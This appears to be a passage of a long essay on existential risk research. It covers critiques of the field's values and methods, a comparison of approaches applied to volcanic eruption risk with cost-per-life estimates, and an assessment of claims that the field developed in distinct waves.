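Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that the field had been relying on the values of a small and unusual group to answer questions that depend on what people value. For example, researchers would disagree about how bad it would be if a few small groups survived a collapse and lived by hunting and gathering for the next million years, and no model of failing systems could settle the matter. The criticism came from inside two of the field's main institutes, since Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre.

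### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they say rests on three assumptions: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism, a more demanding form of longtermism, holds that the best choice is often the one expected to do the most good for the distant future. Together, the three assumptions imply that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, by exceptional means if necessary.

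They say the approach is clearest in Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013, and more moderate in Ord's *The Precipice*. They describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers match to different degrees, much as countries can be capitalist in different ways.

Probably few people hold all three assumptions. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. But they object that nobody knows which moral view is right, so a field that speaks for all of humanity takes a risk by relying on one. They add that much of the field's money comes from a few very rich people. By December 2021, Coefficient Giving had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, including some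 work on lesser harms.

### How values enter a risk analysis

Bostrom's 2013 definition explicitly depends on reaching technological maturity, so readers can reject it for that reason. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, leaves open what that potential is. He suggested that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what future it wants.

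Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot put off the choice. Suppose a government proposes a permanent ban on redesigning human bodies. A transhumanist would think the ban destroys much of humanity's potential, while someone who fears that an enhanced elite would rule everyone else would see the technology as the danger. Anyone who lists existential risks therefore has to take a side before the Long Reflection begins. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everybody would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction.

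The definitions also don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two researchers could agree on all the evidence about an event and still disagree about whether it was an existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp therefore want to divide the subject into four. Applied to nuclear war, their division gives questions like these:

| Area | Example |
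|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | How likely is a war that kills a billion people? |
| Extinction risk | How much would such a war raise the chance that everyone dies? |
| Extinction ethics | If everyone died, what would make that bad? |
| Existential ethics | If the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society, would that be a disaster? |

Scientific methods suit the first two questions better than the last two. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. A total utilitarian would disagree with her, but both could use the same estimate of how likely extinction is.

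### Response risk

"Response risk" is the danger that an attempt to reduce a risk will itself do harm. Cremer and Kemp took the idea from climate research, where the UN's climate panel counts responses as a source of risk alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is nuclear weapons. The threat of a sudden war served to justify unprecedented military secrecy and giving the US president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. They argue that these changes made the country less democratic and less open, but not necessarily safer. They expect that governments could use the threat of human extinction to claim even stronger emergency powers.

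Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially open to this misuse, because an astronomically valuable future can outweigh almost any harm to people now alive. In 2019 Bostrom considered what would happen if a future invention made it easy to devastate civilisation. He suggested that worldwide surveillance might then be the only protection, perhaps with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator could use this argument.

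Suppose such a system cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.5%, but brought a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who studied only extinction would count this as a gain of half a percentage point, while someone who thought the dictatorship as bad as extinction would count it as a loss of half a point, because the total chance of disaster would rise to 1.5%.

Cremer and Kemp want to keep existential ethics apart from the study of risk, but a researcher needs existential ethics to recognise that the remedy does more harm than good. They acknowledge that judging whether a measure is proportionate will take some debate about existential ethics. Separating the two therefore works better for estimating dangers than for choosing what to do about them.

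### What Cremer and Kemp propose

They ask researchers to do four things:

1. State their moral and factual assumptions openly, and separate risk analysis from ethics where they can.
2. Adopt methods from disaster research and climate science, which cover vulnerability, exposure and responses as well as hazards.
3. Bring in people with more varied disciplines, backgrounds and values.
4. Submit policy recommendations to democratic judgement, for instance by citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

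Cremer and Kemp argue for the last proposal partly because people who will bear a risk should have a say in it. They also cite theoretical work in which varied groups solve problems better than uniform groups of more able individuals. Finally, they expect voters to block extreme measures. They think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a reprint of the paper as a book chapter, repeats the same four requests in a new summary.

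### Do the criticisms depend on a caricature?

Cremer (2021) announced the paper in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and reported there that some people had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. Cremer later agreed there was too little evidence to justify this fear, but pointed out that senior researchers had acted on it anyway.

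Many replies to Cremer's post addressed the argument itself. One commenter thought that most recent work on longtermism does not rely on total utilitarianism or on settling space. Another imagined someone who rejects transhumanism, wants a population of eight billion ordinary humans to continue on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives future people 1% of the weight of people alive today. If each person lives for 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time. At 1% each, they would count for as much as 100 billion present people, more than twelve times the number now alive, so this person would still have a very strong reason to prevent extinction.

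The example shows that people can care a great deal about extinction without being techno-utopians, as Cremer and Kemp had already said. The disagreement begins with the remedies. The person in the example could give up advanced AI for ever without regret, whereas under Bostrom's definition a permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Commenters had a better answer to Cremer and Kemp's claim that it is unclear why a long future without industry would be abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality. One replied that nearly half of all children died young in societies without industry, and another that most of those societies were neither free nor equal. People with very different values may therefore agree that a permanent collapse would be terrible, even if they disagree about a comfortable society that stops inventing things.

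A more general reply is that nobody can take values out of risk analysis. Hicks (2020), in *Comment*, summarises a defence of this view, written with two colleagues in response to a critic who thinks risk assessment should be free of values. Researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. They should demand more evidence to call a virus harmless than to call it dangerous if the first mistake could kill millions and the second would waste some money. The same applies to any estimate of extinction risk. But Cremer and Kemp agree that risk analysis will always depend partly on values. They want researchers to declare their values and limit how much depends on them, and this reply is no argument against that.

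### Expected value, surveillance and bans

Cremer and Kemp also argue that expected value is a poor guide when probabilities are tiny and uncertain, and suggest that a simple threshold could keep the field from spending its resources on far-fetched dangers. A commenter objected that such a threshold would also count against voting. In most US states, one person's chance of deciding a presidential election is below 1 in 10 million. Suppose it is exactly that, and that the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each. The vote is then worth

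$30 billion × 1/10,000,000 = $3,000

so it is well worth casting. A voter who ignored every chance below one in a million would stay at home. The commenter added that the known alternatives to expected value have serious problems too, and that Bostrom and others under attack had been the first to point out the puzzles, such as Pascal's mugging, in the academic literature.

This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but it doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's other complaint, that the probabilities are mostly guesses. Polls and past results give some idea of how close an election will be, but nobody has similar evidence about whether one more researcher will prevent human extinction.

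The same discussion included a complaint that the paper had misread Bostrom. His case for surveillance applies only if technology would otherwise make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He says he is not sure that it would, and he warns that surveillance could help despotic governments. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers interpret his work, and that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. The complaint is fair about Bostrom's own view, since Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need" for extreme surveillance without stating his condition. But response risk concerns what people do with an argument, and a government that wanted more surveillance could also omit the condition.

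Cremer and Kemp think the field dismisses bans on dangerous technologies too quickly. They cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. One commenter noted that the researchers had also run into serious technical problems, so the treaty may not be why they stopped. Others pointed out that bans need enforcement, and doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a powerful technology without the kind of global authority that Cremer and Kemp distrust.

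The paper partly answers this when it argues that the main creators of such dangers are often powerful states, military industries and very large technology firms. If so, inspectors could watch a few big organisations and leave everyone else alone. That would not help in the case that most worried Bostrom, where a small group could build the weapon.

### Would citizens judge better?

The proposal for democratic judgement drew some of the sharpest objections. One commenter argued that majorities have often been badly wrong about morality, for example about slavery and the position of women, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were right to disagree with them. The commenter also thought that the theoretical results in favour of large groups assume that voters are not biased in the same direction.

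In a simple model of how shared bias affects group judgment, 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Adding voters would make the majority even more likely to be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

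Cremer replied that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens. An assembly that hears expert evidence might well avoid some shared mistakes. But its organisers have to choose the experts and the questions, and those choices can decide the result. Schubert and colleagues' survey on Parfit's comparison showed that the way a question is put can reverse the majority view.

Another commenter challenged the evidence that democracies make war less likely. Democracies seldom fight one another, but most studies find little or no link between democracy and going to war in general. That weakens one of Cremer and Kemp's supporting claims, though they also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines.

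Future generations are a harder problem, because they cannot vote or sit in an assembly, and present voters have little reason to pay for refuges that would mainly benefit people not yet born. Cremer and Kemp do not explain how an assembly would represent them. A commenter who was otherwise sympathetic to the paper thought that funding by consensus would rule out neglected causes and risky projects, the kinds effective altruists most want to find. These objections apply more strongly to letting assemblies allocate research money than to asking them to approve a policy such as mass surveillance, because the people affected by such a policy are alive to object.

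### "Simple" and "complex" risk

The argument about methods continued separately from the one about values. At an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam in 2022, a speaker contrasted two approaches to studying existential risk. People who use the "simple" approach treat dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics as largely separate, estimate the risk from each and look for the best place to spend money. People who use the "complex" approach think the risk comes mostly from connections that nobody can fully predict. They prefer exploring what could happen (foresight) to predicting what will happen (forecasting).

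The speaker criticized the distinction between direct risks, which could kill everyone, and indirect risks, which only make other disasters more likely. For example, if a pandemic spread through international trade, governments might cut transport to stop it. If climate change had already damaged harvests, the combination could cause famine and then extinction. Neither the disease nor the warming would have been enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask which was the direct risk.

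That is a good reason not to dismiss climate change just because it has no obvious way of killing everyone, but it does not show that setting priorities is impossible. A funder needs to know how much the total risk would fall with less warming, and this question does not depend on whether the risk is direct or indirect. The answer will be very uncertain, but so are the estimates for single hazards.

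The speaker argued only that the simple approach was incomplete, not that it was wrong, and openly acknowledged the difficulties of the other. One way to handle complexity is to avoid entering unknown territory, which is the idea behind the planetary boundaries. This fails when every option is dangerous. For example, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could bring new risks, but so could letting the planet warm, and a rule of caution gives no basis for choosing between them.

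Supporters of a broader field later published a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum calling for pluralism, meaning room for many methods and moral outlooks. Critics asked for specifics. One wanted to know how a community that did not aim for agreement would decide which views, such as racism, to exclude. A defender replied that the statement was vague on purpose, to open a discussion. The defender then listed some projects, including mapping chains of cause and effect to find the best places to intervene, studying the organisations that create the most risk, and developing a conservative political philosophy of existential risk.

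The list was a better answer than the defence of vagueness, because other researchers can try its projects and see whether they produce anything useful. The defender also claimed that the field would have considered pausing advanced AI much sooner if AI specialists had talked more with specialists in cooling the planet. That is possible but speculative.

### Existential security

Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which humanity has reduced existential risk to a very low level. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, used the same phrase in 2020 for a policy framework. He wanted governments to treat human-made threats to humanity's survival as security problems that justify exceptional measures, much as they already do with threats to the nation.

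In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with making explicit what others in the field had left vague, but worry about where his framework could lead. One of their concerns is the difference between a threat and a risk. If the police learn that a particular group is preparing to release a virus, they face a threat and can arrest its members. The risk that somebody might one day release one is much less definite and could involve anyone with the right training and equipment. A government that treats the risk as a security emergency may therefore end up watching thousands of innocent people, with no obvious point at which to stop.

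Hobson and Corry also ask who would act for "humanity". People differ in how exposed they are to global dangers and how much they contribute to them, and the word can hide these differences. There is no world government to settle the matter, so the most powerful countries might present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of a global security elite.

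This adds to Cremer and Kemp's argument by explaining how a remedy can get out of control. It remains a warning, since they do not examine a case in which a government used existential risk in this way. Doing too little is also dangerous. An outbreak can cross borders in days, and countries that waited to agree on what "humanity" means would respond too late. Time limits and independent courts might reduce the danger of abuse without preventing emergency action.

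More recent papers have treated values in opposite ways. In 2025 Arnscheidt and colleagues avoided the value-laden term "existential risk", roughly as Cremer and Kemp had recommended. The "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Assadi proposed in 2026 give values a larger role. To choose among them, someone has to judge whether a law or a world government would make all later civilisation a few per cent worse. People are likely to disagree about this far more than about extinction. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that governments should have to renew major treaties periodically, which would at least give later generations a chance to correct the judgement.

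## Large volcanic eruptions studied in three ways, and what each approach gives up

Researchers have used all three approaches to study volcanoes and disagree about which eruptions matter most. Volcanologists grade eruptions by how much material they throw out, and each step up the scale means roughly ten times as much. The Icelandic eruption that grounded flights across Europe in 2010 was a 4, Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 was a 6, and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 was a 7. Toba, also in Indonesia, was close to a 9 when it erupted about 74,000 years ago.

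### Could an eruption end humanity?

Toba was probably the largest eruption that humans have lived through. Its sulphur gas formed droplets in the stratosphere that reflected sunlight, much as soot would block it in a nuclear winter. In the late 1990s some researchers argued that the resulting cold almost wiped out our species.

Recent evidence from Africa suggests instead that the Toba eruption had a limited impact. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer forms on the lake bed in the wetter months and a light one in the dry season, when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients and tiny algae called diatoms bloom. These layers allowed the researchers to follow the climate almost season by season.

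They found a layer of Toba's ash 0.3 millimetres thick. Just above it are an unusually thick light layer and then a faint dark one, which suggests a cool, windy dry season followed by weak rains. The lake recovered within two years. Park and colleagues estimate that the region cooled by no more than 1 °C, and probably no more than about 0.5 °C. Ordinary changes in climate produced similar layers in the following decades.

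One lake near the equator cannot represent the whole world's climate. The same mud shows that Toba erupted in the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of the droplets north, so Europe and Asia may have cooled more. Even so, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues found that people lived in northern India before and after the eruption (*Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, 2020).

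*Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026), however, reports a gap in human remains and tools in south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have caused a local extinction. But a gap of 20,000 years is weak evidence about an event whose effects lasted a few years. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* (2026) reports that after a later eruption, about 7,300 years ago, the population collapsed right beside the volcano but grew in some other places nearby.

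Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are a more plausible cause of extinction. They probably contributed to three of the five great mass extinctions. According to *Extinction of the human species*, they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one beginning in any given century is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000.

### One chance in 30 trillion

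In *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, Vasco Grilo tried to estimate the risk of extinction from explosive eruptions. Grilo relied on a 2024 climate study by McGraw and colleagues, who argued that very large eruptions cool the planet less than their size suggests, because more sulphur produces bigger droplets, which reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the air sooner. McGraw and colleagues thought cooling was unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C however large the eruption, though it could reach 5 °C under their most pessimistic assumptions.

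Grilo multiplied three probabilities:

- a 1 in 74,000 chance each year of an eruption worse than Toba
- a 0.25% chance that the droplets are even smaller than McGraw's most pessimistic case, so that the world cools by at least 5 °C
- a one in a million chance that this cooling kills everyone

The result is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or 1 in 30 trillion. Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 over a century, is about 30 million times higher, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

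The last of the three inputs is the weakest. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, but that gives the risk in an ordinary year rather than one when harvests have failed around the world. Grilo also assumed that people would adapt about as well as if they shared food equally and wasted none at home. The objection that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised about particle colliders, that the calculation itself may be wrong, also applies to a result this small.

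Michael Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, replied to Grilo that an eruption alone was extremely unlikely to cause extinction. He worried that it could leave the world less able to survive a second disaster. The last eruption of magnitude 8 or more was about 26,000 years ago in New Zealand, before people began farming. Past survival is therefore weak evidence about whether a civilisation that depends on world trade would collapse, or whether it would recover.

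### The one in six estimate

Cassidy is better known in this field for work on smaller, more frequent eruptions. In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a comment article in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more this century at one in six.

Cassidy explained the figure to Leffer, in *Humanity Is ‘Woefully Unprepared’ for a Major Volcanic Eruption*. Researchers had counted 97 sulphur spikes at least as large as Tambora's in polar ice covering about 60,000 years, or roughly one every 625 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a century is

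1 − e^(−100/625) ≈ 15%

or about one in seven. Cassidy reached one in six by adding a separate chance of 1 in 150 for magnitude 8, but the 97 spikes already include those eruptions, and the sum is still closer to one in seven.

The difference is too small to matter. The rate is a larger source of uncertainty. The University of Cambridge says it is twice the earlier estimate. At the earlier rate, the chance would be about 8%. The ice also provides a record of sulphur rather than of the eruption's size, though sulphur is what cools the climate.

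### Volcanoes and asteroids

Cassidy and Mani argued that a large eruption would have similar effects on the climate to the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, but is hundreds of times more likely. Governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroid defence, including a NASA mission to test whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, which cost about $330 million, according to ScienceAlert. Nobody spends anything comparable on preparing for large eruptions. Volcanologists have since founded a charity for this purpose, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, whose launch post, *Introducing*, reports just over £92,000 in money and donated services.

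The comparison may understate the difference in risk. An asteroid more than a kilometre across has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth this century, so the eruption is about 20,000 times more likely. The impact risk is low partly because astronomers have tracked most such asteroids. This counts in favour of the money already spent on asteroids, but it also suggests that more money would now achieve less.

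Asteroid impacts are more tractable, however, because astronomers can predict one years ahead and might prevent it, whereas nobody can stop an eruption. Cassidy and Mani therefore put more weight on finding dangerous volcanoes and warning people. Scientists know where only a handful of the 97 eruptions happened, and only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby. The two researchers want better monitoring, including a dedicated satellite. Einat Lev, a volcanologist at Columbia University who did not work on the article, told Eos that such satellites would be a "game changer" because some volcanoes change within weeks (*People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes*).

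Cassidy and Mani also want research into reducing eruptions or their effects. This might mean speeding up the removal of sulphur droplets from the stratosphere, or learning to release gas from magma before it explodes. Drillers looking for geothermal energy have accidentally hit small pockets of magma several times without causing much damage. Cassidy accepts that research on manipulating eruptions carries "obvious and worrying risks", which makes such research an example of what Cremer and Kemp call response risk.

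### What would a volcano programme achieve?

Cassidy told Leffer that magnitude 7 eruptions, which happen about every 600 years, cause losses that average about a billion dollars a year. That estimate is low, because Cassidy also put the loss from a smaller, magnitude 6 eruption at up to $7 trillion, and a loss of that size every 625 years would average about $11 billion a year. The suggested investment was several tens of millions of dollars.

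The same method gives a rough cost per life saved:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a magnitude 7 or larger eruption | 1 in 625 a year | Ice cores |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | Guess |
| Share of those deaths the programme prevents | 5% | Guess |
| Cost of the programme | $50 million a year | Guess, in line with Cassidy's suggestion |

The expected benefit is

10 million × 1/625 × 5% = 800 lives a year

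at a cost of $62,500 per life.

The cost per life depends heavily on the assumed number of deaths. Grilo guessed that Tambora killed about 213,000 people in all, or 0.02% of the world's population at the time. The same share of today's population would be 1.6 million, which raises the cost to about $390,000 per life. If an eruption today killed 100 million people, the cost would fall to $6,250 per life. The 5% is no more certain, and nobody has published a proper cost-effectiveness study that could replace it.

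Even so, the estimate is useful for some decisions. By the US Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, the programme is excellent value even in the worst of these cases. But Grilo estimates that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor should probably give to them unless the programme would also prevent something much worse than the deaths counted here.

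### Small eruptions in the wrong place

*Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024; first appeared in 2021) argues that an eruption's location can matter more than its size, whereas both of the previous studies assume that larger eruptions are worse. The Icelandic eruption of 2010 cost the world economy about $5 billion, mainly because it closed European airspace. Pinatubo's eruption was about a hundred times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices.

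They looked for "pinch points", places where important shipping lanes, air routes or undersea cables pass close to volcanoes that could produce eruptions of magnitude 3 to 6. They found seven: Taiwan, the border between China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest.

The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, carries at least 17 undersea cables. An eruption there could cause damage in this order:

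1. The eruption sets off an underwater landslide.
2. The landslide cuts cables that connect China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.
3. Internet and telephone services fail across the region.
4. Banks and traders cannot communicate, and the disruption reaches financial markets elsewhere.

Ash or a tsunami could close the strait to ships at the same time.

Most of this happened in 2006, when an earthquake near Taiwan caused underwater landslides that cut nine cables in the strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, and financial markets suffered. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. This is better evidence than most systems research can offer, but it shows a serious disruption followed by a recovery.

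Mani and colleagues do not give the probability of an eruption at any of the seven places, and it is not clear that any of the scenarios would be a global catastrophe. The largest loss they cite, from a magnitude 6 eruption of Mount Rainier near Seattle, is $7.63 trillion over five years. That is between 1 and 2% of what the world produces in that time, and less than even the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed as a threshold for a global catastrophe. To reach that scale, the damage would have to spread further, for example by stopping food shipments for months. Mani and colleagues call for research on how that could happen.

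### Which eruptions, and what to do about them

Someone who cares only about extinction would study eruptions at least as large as Toba's. Grilo concludes that these eruptions deserve little of the money meant for preventing extinction, and would spend it on AI instead. Cassidy and Mani concentrate on magnitude 7 eruptions and want to find the volcanoes that could produce them, monitor them and prepare the people nearby. Mani, Tzachor and Cole concentrate on magnitudes 3 to 6 and want governments and companies to make infrastructure less fragile. These last two approaches need different measures, because a satellite would not protect the cables in the Luzon Strait and extra cables would not save a harvest.

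The last two studies answer different questions, and both sets of recommendations could be right. Lara Mani, who works at the Cambridge centre, co-wrote both studies, so their differences don't reflect a dispute between rival groups of researchers.

The same differences appear in research on other dangers:

| | Outcome approach | Prioritisation approach | Systems approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Decide which end states to avoid, and what could lead to them | Find where extra effort does the most good | Find the weaknesses that let failures spread |
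| Typical method | Definitions, thought experiments, evidence from past disasters | Expected value calculations | Maps of connections, scenarios, simulations |
| Data needed | Evidence on survival and recovery | The probability and harm of each danger, and the cost and effect of each remedy | Detailed knowledge of infrastructure, trade and institutions |
| Value assumptions | What makes a future worth having | How much future people and tiny probabilities count | Which systems are worth protecting, often left unstated |
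| Ease of checking | Past survival can be checked, but permanence cannot | Some frequencies can be checked, but the effect of spending rarely can | Single links can be checked, but whole cascades rarely can |
| Usefulness to a policymaker | Shows what to avoid at almost any cost, but not how | Gives a ranking and a budget | Shows where to act and who could do it, but not where to start |
| Characteristic error | Ignoring disasters just short of the threshold | Trusting a precise answer built on guesses | Treating every connection as a route to catastrophe |

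The errors are hard to avoid because each comes from something the approach does well. A clear threshold makes it easy to ignore whatever falls below it. A number is easy to use without its caveats. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, complains that people have made major life decisions based on Ord's table without examining how the disasters would happen. Cooke also acknowledges the weaknesses of systems research. One of its best-known theories holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex organisations whose parts depend closely on one another, and critics have called it vague and hard to test.

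### Using the approaches in sequence

Because the approaches answer different questions, a government could use them one after another. For volcanoes, it might proceed like this:

1. **Choose the outcomes.** The government decides that it wants to prevent a famine that kills a tenth of humanity, as well as any permanent collapse, and says roughly how much worse the second would be.
2. **Trace the routes.** Systems researchers work out how an eruption could lead there. A magnitude 7 eruption might spoil harvests in several exporting countries, which then ban exports. Broken cables in the Luzon Strait would be expensive, but unless researchers can connect them to food supplies, they belong in a different budget.
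3. **Compare the remedies.** Economists estimate what each remedy would cost and how many lives it would save. The remedies might include a satellite, grain reserves and an agreement not to ban exports, which Cassidy has suggested.
4. **Check for new dangers.** Someone asks whether the chosen remedy could itself lead to one of the outcomes from the first step.

The order matters because if the government began by ranking hazards by their chance of causing extinction, it would drop volcanoes before anyone had looked at the effects on food and trade. Mapping connections first, without choosing any outcomes, would give it no reason to stop, since almost everything in the world economy is connected.

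The government would probably have to repeat some steps. In the estimate above, the plausible number of deaths ranged from 1.6 million to 100 million, which changed the cost per life by a factor of about 60. Better research on how an eruption would affect food supplies could therefore improve the decision more than counting sulphur spikes more exactly.

### Where the approaches conflict

Even combining the approaches well would not settle some disagreements, such as whether to put numbers on the indirect effects of a disaster. Cassidy told Grilo that doing so when the factors are this uncertain "seems deeply unscientific". Grilo answered that if he had only called the risk low, readers might have assumed anything from zero to 0.01% a year, and that people who call for more spending rely on numbers even if they don't state them. Grilo is right that a decision about money implies some estimate,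 but a figure of 1 in 30 trillion suggests far more knowledge than anyone has, and it would be more honest to give a wide range and the reasons for it.

They also disagreed about combinations of disasters. Grilo argued that extinction becomes less likely the more things have to go wrong, while Cassidy pointed out that past collapses rarely had a single cause. Grilo's point is true, but the disasters may not be independent, since famine after an eruption could make war more likely.

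The deepest conflict is about whether a disaster short of extinction matters nearly as much as extinction itself. If the $50 million programme also reduced the existential risk from eruptions by 5%, which is another guess, the extra benefit would depend on whose estimate of the risk we use and whether we count future people. For simplicity, we treat that risk as a risk of extinction. To count future people, we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, though Thorstad would consider it far too high.

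| Estimate of the risk | Extra benefit, counting the 8 billion people now alive | Extra benefit, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 1 in 10,000 a century | 400 lives a year | 500 million lives a year |
| Grilo: 1 in 30 trillion a year | Far less than one life a year | About 17 lives a year |

The programme already saves 800 lives a year by reducing deaths in smaller disasters. On Grilo's estimate, those lives are nearly all of its value, even for someone who counts every future person equally. For the same person, they would be a very small part of its value on Ord's estimate, and that person might spend the money on helping a few survivors rebuild instead of on saving as many people as possible. More research on volcanoes could narrow the gap between the two risk estimates, but it could not settle how much future people should count.

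## Has the field passed through distinct phases?

In the 2020s researchers used all three approaches to study volcanoes, and Lara Mani co-wrote papers that used two of them. This looks more like approaches being used side by side than a field moving from one phase to the next. But approaches that began at different times can coexist, so Beard and Torres's claim about three waves may still hold, depending on what they mean by a wave.

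### A prehistory and three waves

Beard and Torres treat each wave as a paradigm, the term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used for the concepts and practices a group of researchers shares. They distinguish the waves by four criteria, which form the columns below. They place a prehistory of novelists and worried scientists before the first wave.

| | Definitions | Values | Classification | Methods |
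|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistory | Extinction or collapse, with no common term | Scientists' responsibility for what they discover | One danger at a time | Fiction; single-cause analysis |
| First wave, from 2002 | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | By outcome and by cause | Single-cause analysis; the doomsday argument and similar reasoning |
| Second wave, after 2009 | Loss of much of the future's expected value | Doing the most good; longtermism | By importance, tractability and neglectedness | Expected value, Bayesian probability, surveys, toy models |
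| Third wave, with examples from 2014 | Looser, often a named scenario such as collapse | Several moral views side by side | By critical system, vulnerability and exposure | Systems thinking, with specialists from many fields |

On their account, each wave helped start the next. Transhumanists put their hopes in gene editing, nanotechnology and advanced AI, but some of them realised that these technologies could kill everyone. They could not give up the technologies without giving up their goal, so they needed a field to study how to develop them safely. Most of these researchers later embraced effective altruism, which brought money and recruits. As the field grew, it attracted earth scientists, lawyers and disaster specialists, who brought the methods of the third wave.

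### What the caveats leave

Beard and Torres accept that the waves overlapped in time and membership, and think that scholars who moved between them may not have noticed much change in their own thinking. In Kuhn's account, a new paradigm normally displaces the old one, as Copernicus's astronomy displaced Ptolemy's, so overlapping waves are paradigms only in a weaker sense.

Two claims hold despite the caveats. The first is that each way of working became prominent at roughly the stated date. The second is that definitions, values, classifications and methods changed together, so someone who knows how a researcher defines existential risk can guess the rest.

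Dating a burst of growth to the years after 2009 is fairly easy to defend. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* lists six organisations that began work on existential risks between 2011 and 2016.

The claim that everything changed together is weaker. Beard and Torres themselves say that first-wave researchers mostly took their methods from the concerned scientists, and the doomsday argument also predates 2002. The definition that marks the second wave comes from a 2015 paper, published six years after the wave began. The surveys, toy models and personal estimates of that wave also had a long history.

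Some authors also appear in more than one row of the table. Owen Cotton-Barratt co-wrote the 2015 definition and also the 2020 paper on three layers of defence, which Beard and Torres put in the third wave. They also discuss Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous inventions and surveillance under the third wave, but concede that it keeps the earlier focus on hazards.

The history of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shows a real change of focus, but one that is hard to date. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. By 2010 that work was winding down because its likely impact looked small compared with catastrophic risks and AI. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and began hiring technical AI safety researchers that year. Its main subject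 therefore changed at about the time the second wave was growing.

But the reasoning behind the change was older. In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that it would pursue the questions where new insights would bring the greatest benefit. This is close to the prioritisation approach, and it came three years before Giving What We Can was founded. In 2006 the institute also launched the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Beard and Torres associate with effective altruism.

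Funding also affected the choice of subject. The European Union paid for the enhancement project. The institute then had three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg admits that it did some less relevant work to pay the bills. A historian who looked only at the institute's early publications could mistake the funders' interests for the researchers' own.

### How to tell phases from parallel growth

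If the phases were real, they should have left traces in what researchers cite, how they work and who they are.

| | If the field moved through phases | If the approaches ran in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| References | Newer papers rely on a different set of earlier works | Papers of all dates share many of the same sources |
| Methods | The mix changes sharply around particular dates | Each method keeps a fairly steady share |
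| People | Newcomers bring the new approach, and established researchers leave or convert | The same people, or separate groups, use different approaches at the same time |

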